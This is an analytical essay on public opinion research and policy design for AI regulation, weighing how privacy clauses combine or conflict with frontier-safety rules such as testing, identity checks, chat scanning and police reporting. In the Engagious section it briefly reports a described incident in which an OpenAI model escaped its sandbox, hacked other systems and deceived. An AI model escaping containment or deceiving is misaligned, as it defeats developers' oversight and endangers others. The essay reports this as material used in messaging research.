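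Messages about AI harms such as bias might win support for frontier safety rules. FrameWorks wants people to see AI as something that humans design and can therefore govern. Voters who believe that may be more likely to find inspections sensible than voters who think AI is beyond anyone's control. After reading about bias, FrameWorks's interviewees suggested more government regulation and better transparency. It is unclear whether they would also support testing AI for bioweapons risks.

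### Which messages people pick

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked what would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. The paper comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, with co-authors from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about eighteen messages, three on each of six themes.

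The survey used maximum difference scaling, also known as best-worst scaling. Each participant saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. They did this fifteen times with different sets of four, and each message appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appears 100 times, with 40 picks as best and 10 as worst, scores (40 − 10) / 100 = 0.3. Because people have to choose, they can't mark almost everything as important, as they often do with ratings.

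Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. That theme was the worst or second-worst for most population groups, but it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. One unusual message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, lowered the average for mental health.

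The result is bad for messages about extinction but less bad for frontier-risk rules than it first seems. The rules also target weapons of mass destruction, a theme that outscored inequality and mental health. It did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants. A senator could defend the testing bill as protection against these weapons without mentioning extinction.

The scores are also relative, so a message that ranks last may still have an effect. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines did change what people thought. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone acted. Participants predicted which message would move them, and people don't always predict this well. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely thought of their own job as a political matter. Many felt it was up to them to retrain.

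Privacy wasn't among the six themes, so the ranking can't show where it would have come. Each message also appeared on its own, so the ranking can't show whether adding a sentence about weapons would make a message about jobs do better or worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the failure of existential messages: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. If people do engage more with AI harms they can relate to their own lives, privacy messages should work reasonably well, since almost everyone has data to lose. But many people have never noticed any consequence of losing it, and a child's suicide or a lost job is much easier to picture.

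The paper also argues that anger about everyday harms would put AI higher on the political agenda, and that politicians would respond with safety tests, independent audits and transparency rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. As evidence that everyday harms can raise interest in regulation, it cites Google searches for "AI regulation". These stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, and the lawsuit that followed.

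Looking up AI regulation doesn't show that a person supports a rule, and someone who does so after reading about a chatbot and a teenager probably wants protection for teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the campaign could end in age limits for chatbots, or in symbolic bans that do nothing about the most capable models. They think campaigners can prevent this by presenting each harm as evidence that the whole industry needs oversight. They didn't ask their 1,063 participants any questions that would show whether this works, such as whether a message about children made them more favourable to tests of frontier models.

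### From everyday harms to an escaped model

The research firm Engagious tested something close to the campaign that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. It combined privacy, catastrophe and regulation in a single script and played it to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants.

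The script that Engagious ended up recommending moves through four stages:

1. current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy
2. a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment where developers test a model, then hacked others and engaged in deception
3. possible catastrophes, caused by people using AI or by AI acting alone
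4. six policies, including tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy, reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

Engagious had expected that starting with familiar problems would earn the speaker enough credibility to introduce catastrophic risk. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, it supported the argument about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on August 13 and 20, the script replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the escaped model, which Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

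The first round may matter more than the second for the question of bundling. If worry about present harms spread easily to catastrophe, the opening of the script should have made the catastrophic part much easier to believe. But after hearing about everyday harms, the conservatives still found the catastrophic part implausible until there was a real event to point to. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could mobilise people against nuclear war, when warnings about AI had not, because people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

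Participants weren't randomly assigned to the scripts used in each round, though, so the groups may simply have differed. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that it is dehumanising. It added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction or Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Any of these changes, or the two or three weeks of news between rounds, could have helped.

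Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which agrees with Quinnipiac's poll. The argument about catastrophe might still make people care enough to act, but Engagious doesn't report how strongly participants held their views on the policies.

The groups also reacted to how Engagious described government. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific measures but disliked the idea of "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. A privacy passage that dwells on state surveillance would reinforce both sets of doubts.

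Engagious also tested an opposing script, but it was optimistic, with promises about health, food and the economy, and participants didn't believe much of it. Opponents of the senator's bill would probably warn instead about government influence over companies, as in the AI Policy Institute's question on testing.

Privacy was one of five current problems on the list, and Engagious gives no separate result for it. People liked the script, but that doesn't show whether mentioning privacy helped, hurt or made no difference.

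### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to three groups that saw a privacy message, a frontier-risk message or both. Hoes and Gilardi used the most similar method, with separate groups for immediate and existential harms but no combined group. Engagious had a combined script but nothing to compare it with.

An experiment to fill the gap needs a control group as well as the three that read a message. The figures in this table are invented, and stand for the share of each group that supports a rule making developers test their most capable models:

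| Group | What participants read | Support for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A text unrelated to AI | 70% |
| Privacy | AI companies use private messages without consent | 72% |
| Frontier risk | AI companies may lose control of their own systems | 76% |
| Both | The two texts together | 74% |

The combined leaflet raises support by four points compared with no leaflet, but the leaflet on frontier risk alone raises it by six, so adding the privacy text reduces the gain by two points. A campaigner who tested only the combined leaflet against no leaflet would miss this reduction. The privacy group shows whether worry about data alone raises support for testing, and here it does, by two points. If the two effects simply added up, support in the combined group would reach 78%. The shortfall of four points would be a sign of dilution or of competition for the reader's attention.

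The combined text is longer than the others, so a drop in support might come from its length rather than the privacy argument. To test this, a fifth group could read the frontier-risk text plus a second frontier-risk argument as long as the privacy text. Researchers would also want to test two versions of the combined text, one that puts the two complaints side by side and one that explains how the same outside inspection could uncover both misuse of data and a dangerous model. Frame bridging theory predicts that the second version would do better, as does the finding that irrelevant arguments dilute a message while relevant ones do not. Researchers should also randomize the order of the two texts.

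The questions researchers ask afterwards matter as much as the texts. Plain questions about safety standards leave little room for support to rise, so participants should hear an objection before they answer. The survey should also record how strongly they support the rule, where they rank AI among other issues, and whether they will sign a real petition. Questions about trust in government and the likelihood of catastrophe would help explain why support rose or fell. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

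Such an experiment is affordable if the effects are fairly large. Researchers need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is between four and five percentage points when support is around 70%. Four groups would take about 6,300 people, compared with 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's last study. Detecting the two-point loss in the invented example would take more than 7,000 people per group. Finding out whether a privacy message has a different effect on people who already support testing and those who don't would take about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself, if the two camps were the same size and the difference between them were as large as that effect.

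## Experiments on laws that combine several aims

If a privacy clause is in the bill as well as the leaflet, voters have to judge the law as a whole. A conjoint experiment can show how much of the bill's support comes from that clause, which a poll on the finished bill can't.

### Isolating one clause

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people choose between two bills. Both require developers to test their most capable models before release and report incidents within 72 hours, but only Bill A also bars them from training on private messages without consent. If 560 people choose Bill A, the privacy clause accounts for the entire 120-person gap, because the bills are otherwise identical.

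Real bills differ in many ways at once, and a survey can't compare every combination. In a conjoint experiment, a computer picks each feature of each bill at random, so bills with a privacy clause have, on average, the same fines, regulators and testing duties as bills without one. The clause's effect is the difference between how often people choose bills that have it and how often they choose bills that don't. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect.

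An average can hide what the senator most needs to know. Suppose the bills vary in only two ways, and these invented shares of people support each version:

| | No privacy clause | Privacy clause | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Required testing | 60% | 64% | 4 |

The clause adds seven points of support on average, but only four when a bill requires testing, as the senator's does. Researchers can detect this difference only if they also test for interactions, that is, whether one feature changes the effect of another.

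Most conjoint experiments make people pick one of two bills. Someone who dislikes both must still choose, so the results show which bill people prefer but not whether a majority supports either one. Many researchers therefore also ask people to rate each bill separately.

### Climate packages

Most of the evidence on packages concerns climate policy, because American campaigners have argued for years over whether to combine emissions cuts with measures on jobs, wages and housing. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) supplied the main evidence in favour of combining them. According to McConnell's (2022) *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue*, people in their experiments supported climate policy more when it came with affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of the study, *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support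 for climate action*, reports that a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points. It adds that social and economic programmes were particularly effective at raising support among people of colour.

Accounts of the study differ on whether combined packages raised support among Republicans. Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) wrote in an essay that such packages expand support "even among Republicans". But Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, say the study found higher support among Democrats and no change among Republicans. If the later account is right, the packages raised overall support for climate policy but also widened the gap between the parties.

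Marshall and colleagues then ran their own test and found no gain in support. In August and September 2021 they randomly assigned 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, to five groups. One group rated four climate policies on their own, including a carbon tax whose revenue goes back to taxpayers. The other groups rated the same policies with something added. Answers ran from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

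| Added to the climate policy | Change in average support | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| A pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The last two columns leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative. The survey offered four answers, a third of a point apart, so a fall of 0.08 is equivalent to about one person in four moving down one answer.

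The two additions that lowered support each put off one political camp without attracting more of the other. Social justice measures, such as reserving a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities, reduced support among conservatives, and the pause in regulations reduced it among liberals. The pause also halved the gap between the two camps, from 0.27 to 0.13, so a campaigner who looked only at polarisation would have missed the drop in support.

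Marshall and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to what they dislike in a package than to what they like. If so, each unwelcome clause would lose more supporters than an equally welcome one would gain. They couldn't check this because they didn't ask what people thought of the added policies separately.

Their test of economic redistribution is the closest to a replication of Bergquist and colleagues' study. With a standard error of 0.02, the true change probably lies between −0.04 and +0.04, so any effect is likely small. But the redistribution group saw one of four clauses with each policy. These included monthly cash payments and a tax rise on households earning over $400,000, and only the clause on unionised energy jobs closely matches one that Climate Advocacy Lab lists as a success. The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different clauses. Neither supports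 the idea that adding popular-sounding aims reliably raises support.

### What a name can do to a package

Grist reported that 82% of voters in a December 2018 poll had not heard of the Green New Deal, a plan to combine large public investment in clean energy with jobs and labour protections. After pollsters explained the plan, 81% supported it, including 64% of Republicans, according to Gizmodo.

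*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) compares that poll with another run four months later, after the plan had become national news. Support among Republicans had fallen sharply, and it was lowest among those who had heard the most about the plan. Democrats' support stayed high however much they had heard. Republicans who watched Fox News were more likely to know about the plan and to oppose it, even after the researchers controlled for other explanations. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because viewers choose their own channel.

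In early 2021, McConnell ran an experiment on 1,203 residents of rural counties in eleven western states. Everyone rated a policy that would cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. For a randomly chosen group, the question also included the name "Green New Deal". The name alone lowered support by 0.64 on a seven-point scale, or 9.1 percentage points by McConnell's calculation. Support fell by 0.93 among Republicans, whose average was already below neutral, and by 0.29 among Democrats, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding a sentence about local drought, wildfires and heat waves did not clearly restore support. Fewer than 1% of the people the survey tried to reach took part, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

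Neither study shows that bundling caused the trouble, because Gustafson and colleagues did not compare the package with a narrow climate bill, and McConnell changed the name but kept the contents the same. But McConnell notes that party cues influence people most when a subject is complex or unfamiliar, and a bill with many parts is likely to be both.

This weakens one of the encouraging findings in the AI polls. Democrats and Republicans now support mandatory testing equally, at 72%, but most Republicans also supported the Green New Deal before they had heard much about it. A bill can lose that support once people associate it with one party. The best-known AI package so far, the data-centre moratorium, comes from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, and Ocasio-Cortez also introduced the Green New Deal resolution in the House.

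### Seven countries on AI rules

The largest conjoint experiment on AI regulation is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

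- the aim, either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation
- who would develop the rules, either governments or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international.

People preferred safety to innovation, governments to firms and international rules to national ones. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as either of the others. This understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the choice couldn't favor either aim. Where the aims differed, the gap was about 21 points (0.12 / 0.57 = 0.21), so roughly 60% of people must have chosen safety.

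Americans shared the preference for safety and for government but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country except China and India, where it fell just short.

Participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Even the less popular features, such as rules written by technology firms, had average ratings above the midpoint of 4. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that support for regulating AI doesn't depend on getting the design exactly right. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to add a clause to a law. But each average covers every proposal that contained a given feature, so a proposal with all the unpopular features could still have scored below 4. Participants also read no arguments against regulation itself.

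Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to favour government rules more strongly, but left-right ideology made no difference to general support for regulating AI or to which proposals people preferred. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and none of the proposals had a party's name on it. The result may therefore not apply to Americans who belong to a party and hear its leaders attack a bill.

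Trust in government also had no clear link with support for regulation. This is weak evidence against the worry that messages about state surveillance will reduce support for frontier-risk rules by lowering trust in the state. People still preferred governments to technology firms as rule-makers in the policing questions, where the government itself uses the technology, but they had no clear preference in the workplace questions.

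The effects of the three features roughly added up. The largest interaction between two features, safety and government rules, was 1.3 points and could be due to chance, though it reached 2.3 points in a more complicated model. If clauses in AI bills generally behave like this, the senator could estimate a package's effect by adding up the effects of its clauses.

But each proposal in the experiment aimed at either safety or innovation, never both, so the result shows the effect of replacing one aim with another, not of adding a second. The phrase "people's safety against AI harms" is also broad enough to cover both bioweapons and police cameras, much as Gallup's question covered both safety and data security. People who chose safety may therefore have been thinking mainly of privacy.

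### Privacy as a reason to ban an algorithm

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, separated privacy from other concerns. The 2019 experiment showed 932 people in five countries pairs of algorithms and asked which of the two the law should prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including how they handled personal data, whether they discriminated and how many jobs they threatened. The figures below show how much each fault changed the chance that people chose to ban an algorithm, in percentage points. Brackets mark changes that could be due to chance.

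| Fault | Germany | Britain | China | India | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers data without consent | +22 | +14 | (+9) | +8 | (−3) |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | (+4) | (+2) | +9 |
| Puts jobs like the participant's at high risk | +15 | +11 | +7 | +7 | +11 |

(The Indian jobs figure is for a "somewhat high" risk.) Germans and Britons minded the misuse of data at least as much as the threat to their own jobs. Chileans didn't seem to mind it at all. Ehret attributes the difference to people in richer countries giving more weight to ethical questions, although Germany and Britain differ from the other three countries in many other ways.

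Economic benefits didn't make up for ethical faults. Ehret estimated that Germans would be more likely than average to want a ban on an algorithm that took data without consent, discriminated, was impossible to understand and made choices between people and money, even if it created new jobs and threatened none. They would be less likely than average to want a ban on an algorithm without these faults, even if it destroyed jobs and created none.

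The samples were small, averaging under 200 people per country, and came from opt-in panels three years before ChatGPT was released. Participants had to ban one algorithm in each pair, so the percentages don't measure how many wanted a ban at all. However, Ehret found similar patterns when people rated the algorithms separately.

Taking data without consent can be a strong reason for people to support restricting an AI system, and in some places it is a stronger reason than job losses. Here the privacy concern is directly about the system being restricted. The experiment can't show whether the same people would value a consent rule in a bill about bioweapons and escaped AI models, or whether adding the rule would make them like the rest of the bill more.

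### How far this carries over to a frontier bill

Climate packages mostly add benefits for people, such as a job or a cheaper home. Stokes and Mildenberger argue that this answers the opponents' main charge, since fossil-fuel companies present climate reforms as a burden on ordinary households. A duty to test AI models has no obvious cost to households, so a second clause has little to compensate for. Opponents of AI rules tend to warn about government control of companies or about losing ground to China. A consent rule for training data addresses neither concern, and could strengthen the warning about China by leaving American developers with less data than their Chinese rivals.

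Among Marshall and colleagues' additions, infrastructure is probably the best match for privacy, because it appeals to both parties and few people would reject a climate bill over it. Adding it changed support by −0.01. A privacy clause might do as little for a testing bill that most voters already support. But it has one advantage over roads and bridges in a climate bill. It would bind the same companies as the testing duty, so voters could see the two clauses as one policy for holding those companies accountable.

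The preference experiments also don't test the effect of an opposing campaign. Their participants read every clause in neutral wording, without advertisements or party leaders trying to influence them. Advertising firms that object to a consent rule would campaign against the whole bill. The fate of the Green New Deal is a better guide to the effect of such a campaign than any conjoint result.

No published conjoint experiment seems to vary a privacy clause and a frontier-testing clause in the same AI bill. In the closest design, Hemesath and Tepe's *Multidimensional Preferences for Regulating Self-Driving Cars*, about 3,500 people in the United States, Japan and Germany compared sets of rules that varied in six ways, including data protection, product safety and human supervision. Fear of a car crash is very different from fear of a rogue AI system, but the design would be easy to apply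 to frontier AI rules. Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* studies support for regulation in several areas of AI, including data privacy and security.

Such an experiment would be cheaper than the one on messages. If 2,000 Americans each compared nine pairs of bills, researchers could measure the privacy clause's average effect to within one or two points. They would need to include the required-testing bill often enough to measure how the clause affects support for it. They would also need to randomly attach a party's name or an opponent's objection to some of the bills.

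Researchers could also test clauses that the industry wants. Some proposals would bar states from regulating AI, and Congress might trade such a ban for federal safety rules. The ban is roughly comparable to the pause in environmental regulations, which reduced support the most in Marshall and colleagues' study. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, only 16% of likely voters wanted to bar states entirely, while half would let them act until Congress does and another 20% would let them act indefinitely.

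Marshall and colleagues point out that lawmakers often combine policies to win over particular colleagues, whatever the public thinks. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 paired clean energy spending with provisions for oil and gas producers, partly to secure Senator Joe Manchin's vote. Similarly, a privacy clause that does not raise support in a survey could still be worth adding to an AI testing bill if it wins over a committee member whose vote the bill needs.

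## Where privacy protection and frontier-risk rules conflict

The senator's testing duty and the colleague's consent clause fit easily into one bill because a company can obey both without learning anything new about its users. Rules meant to prevent AI disasters need hardly any personal data when they govern what developers do, such as testing a model or publishing a risk assessment. Rules about what users do are harder to reconcile with privacy, because enforcing them requires establishing who the users are and often what they type. Privacy groups and AI safety campaigners are most likely to disagree about rules that require monitoring users.

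### What both sides want

| Tool | Against catastrophe | For privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | An assessor checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon | An assessor checks which personal data went into training |
| Transparency | Developers publish risk assessments and report incidents | Developers publish how often governments demand users' data |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee can reveal an alarming test result | An employee can reveal that the company trains on private messages |
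| Security | Thieves can't steal the model | Thieves can't steal the chats |
| Limits on state surveillance with AI | A government can't use AI to make its own power permanent | Police can't watch everyone at once |

A bill still has to spell out both uses. The RAISE Act, for example, requires developers to protect their models from theft, but none of its duties covers users' chats. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wants chatbot companies to promise to fight bulk demands for user data in court, warn users before complying, and publish how many demands they receive. These promises would not help an inspector find a dangerous model.

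The senator's colleague could borrow a consent clause from a model chatbot bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) released in early 2026 with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay. The bill would stop companies from training on adults' chats without consent, and on children's chats at all. It would also restrict the use of chats for advertising and profiling, and make companies liable when a chatbot injures someone. The more than 70 organisations that have endorsed the bill already want tighter rules on AI companies, but their aim is to protect chatbot users, not to prevent a catastrophe.

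### Who is renting the computers

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so a government could look for dangerous projects by finding out who rents it. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) discusses an American plan to have cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, check who their customers are, as banks already must.

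In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, partly to learn whether foreigners were training AI models in American data centres. The proposal also carried out a 2021 order against malicious cyber activity and applied to cloud infrastructure broadly, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Providers can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so under such a rule they would probably collect Americans' details too.

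ITIF, a think tank focused on technological innovation, raised the privacy objection in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It agreed with the goal but warned that creating and sharing customer information would expose customers to new risks. It also thought the plan would be ineffective and would hurt American cloud companies.

Requiring identity checks only above a computing threshold would remove much of the conflict. If a rented chip performs 10^15 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching the RAISE Act's 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost roughly $56 million. Anyone spending that much is almost certainly a company, and checking its identity would give the state little information about private individuals. But a buyer could split the work among several providers, who could catch this only by comparing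 customer records, the kind of sharing ITIF objected to. A threshold would also miss hackers, who need far less computing power.

AI companies have begun to check identities themselves. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask people who want certain capabilities for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic argues that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that users objected anyway. For anyone who fears the state, the weak point is that Anthropic will hand over identity data in response to a valid legal demand. Anthropic could fix this by having Persona delete the images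 as soon as the check is over.

### Reading and keeping chats

A developer that wants to catch someone asking for help with a biological weapon has to look at what people ask. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations automatically and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers, who can refer a user to the police. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were angry when they learned of this in 2025.

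Other companies do much the same. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations, and that only Google's Gemini warns users in the interface not to enter anything confidential. Reviewed chats can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them, and scores from safety checks for seven. At one provider, letting the company train on chats also extends their storage from 30 days to five years. A consent clause like the colleague's should therefore require companies to ask about training and storage separately.

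EFF argues that chats deserve the same protection as letters and emails, so police need a warrant that specifies what they are looking for. It opposes "reverse" searches, in which police make a company search everybody's records, for instance for anyone who typed a particular phrase. It also wants companies to hold less data, because police and litigants, who already request such data, will eventually ask for whatever exists. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats as possible evidence of copyright infringement, EFF objected that the order disregarded the privacy of millions of people without any reasonable basis for expecting evidence.

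The warrant rule has a gap, however, because it restrains police who request data but not companies that pass on what they find themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting line for child sexual exploitation, or about 870 for every request for content. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one request may cover many users and American law requires companies to report the child abuse material they find.

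A company can scan a message as it arrives without storing it. It could delete everything the scanner clears, keep flagged chats for a fixed period where its advertising and training teams can't reach them, and record who reads them. These measures can reduce the conflict between privacy and safety but can't remove it, because a company with long records is more likely to notice someone who spreads a weapons project over months of innocent-looking questions.

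### Telling the police

On February 10, 2026, a shooter committed a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" without alerting the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not seen the credible and imminent planning that the company's rules then required before reporting an account to the police. OpenAI has since loosened that requirement because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today.

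A looser rule catches more harmless people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them will go on to attack someone. A scanner flags 90 of those 100, and also flags one in a thousand of everybody else. That makes about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 1,000 for each real threat. If expert reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep every real threat, the police still receive reports on about 11 harmless people for each dangerous one. Expert screening reduces police visits, but it requires reviewers to read the private conversations of about 100,000 people.

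Supporters of a legal duty to report accept some of this. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) takes seriously OpenAI's worry that police might turn up at the homes of people who have done nothing wrong, and relies on expert screening to make that rarer. It also concedes that a reporting law may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it isn't clear that a threat is credible and imminent. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could pass such a law but says reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). In the United States, even the existing law is uncertain. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told The Star that it was unclear whether the law that generally shields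 websites from liability for users' posts also covers chatbots (*AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*, 2026). She expects lawsuits to determine when companies must report.

Canada's government responded with Bill C-34 in June. The bill covers social media and chatbots rather than frontier risk, but it is a detailed attempt at a compromise. The first-reading text, published by the Parliament of Canada, doesn't require companies to report users. A new commission would issue guidelines on when a service should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Each large chatbot company would publish any criteria it has for notifying the police and the number of times it did so, unless that number could harm an investigation. When a user expresses an intention to kill, Section 51 would require the chatbot to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

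Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill, argues in the *Epoch Times* that section 51 would force companies to monitor everything and refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police. The text doesn't go that far. Companies would have to direct the user to a service, but the user would decide whether to talk, and under section 12 nothing in the Act requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. Still, a chatbot can't respond to a threat unless some system detects it. Neilson's argument about incentives is stronger. Penalties run up to 3% of worldwide revenue and the duties are vague, so a cautious company may well store and report more than the law requires.

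AI safety advocate Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, saw the same bill differently. He called it "an important first step" in The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), although much would depend on the details. In *Bill C-34* (2026), the Department of Justice Canada names protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill potentially engages.

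### Letting the government test first

Government testing before release raises a different privacy problem. An unreleased model has no customers and so no customer chats, but it may have memorised scraps of personal information from its training data. Testers need access to the model but not to information about users. EFF's demands concern the records that users create, so this testing barely conflicts with them.

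Officials who learn what a model can do may want to use it. An agency that tests whether a model could pick out dissidents from millions of messages also learns whether the agency could use it that way. Supporters of government testing can reply that only officials know enough about classified weapons to test for some of the worst risks. A law could keep the testers separate from agencies that buy AI for policing or war, allow testing only on the developer's computers, and bar testers from asking for user data. These limits might also win over some voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, testing by government experts was less popular than requiring companies to run the tests, though the two questions differed in other ways.

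### Proving your age

Frontier-risk campaigns encounter age checks when they join with child safety, one of the most popular causes available to them. State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). In Congress, the GUARD Act would keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. To identify minors, the bill would require every user to create an account and verify their age before using a covered chatbot, according to Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*.

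The original bill could have covered almost any AI chatbot or search tool, and EFF argued that it would force adults to give up their privacy in order to keep children out. EFF accepts that the bill responds to legitimate concerns but calls it "an age-gating mandate". The bill's sponsors later narrowed it to companions. EFF still opposes the new version because companies would have to tie age checks to users' real identities, and parents who approve of a companion would face hurdles. It has reason to doubt that companies will keep the data safe. In an August letter to the Senate Commerce Committee about similar bills, EFF (2026) cited a data breach at Discord and the hacking of an age-verification company.

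Bill C-34 addresses the breaches by requiring companies that check ages for pornography or social media accounts to destroy the personal information once the check is over, and to use it for nothing else in the meantime. Companies could also estimate a person's age instead of verifying it. Deleting a passport scan would prevent it from being stolen later, but users would still have to trust the company to delete it, and anyone who wants to stay anonymous would still have to reveal something about themselves.

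EPIC's model bill deals with children mainly through liability and limits on data. But to exclude children's chats from its training data, a company must either know which chats are theirs or exclude everyone's. A campaign that adds child safety to a testing bill would do better to restrict what chatbots may do to any user than to require proof of age. Age checks would draw opposition from EFF, which already asks its supporters to lobby against the GUARD Act.

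### Companies or the state

People who fear companies have a reason to want regulation, but people who fear the state may see the regulator as part of the problem. EPIC supports a New Jersey bill that would make chatbot companies liable for harm because, in its view, they have shown that they won't put users' safety ahead of profit. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants "Accountable" Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* attacked the same bill in November. A company that is liable for what its users do after a conversation has a reason to monitor the conversation, so a law aimed at companies can still increase surveillance.

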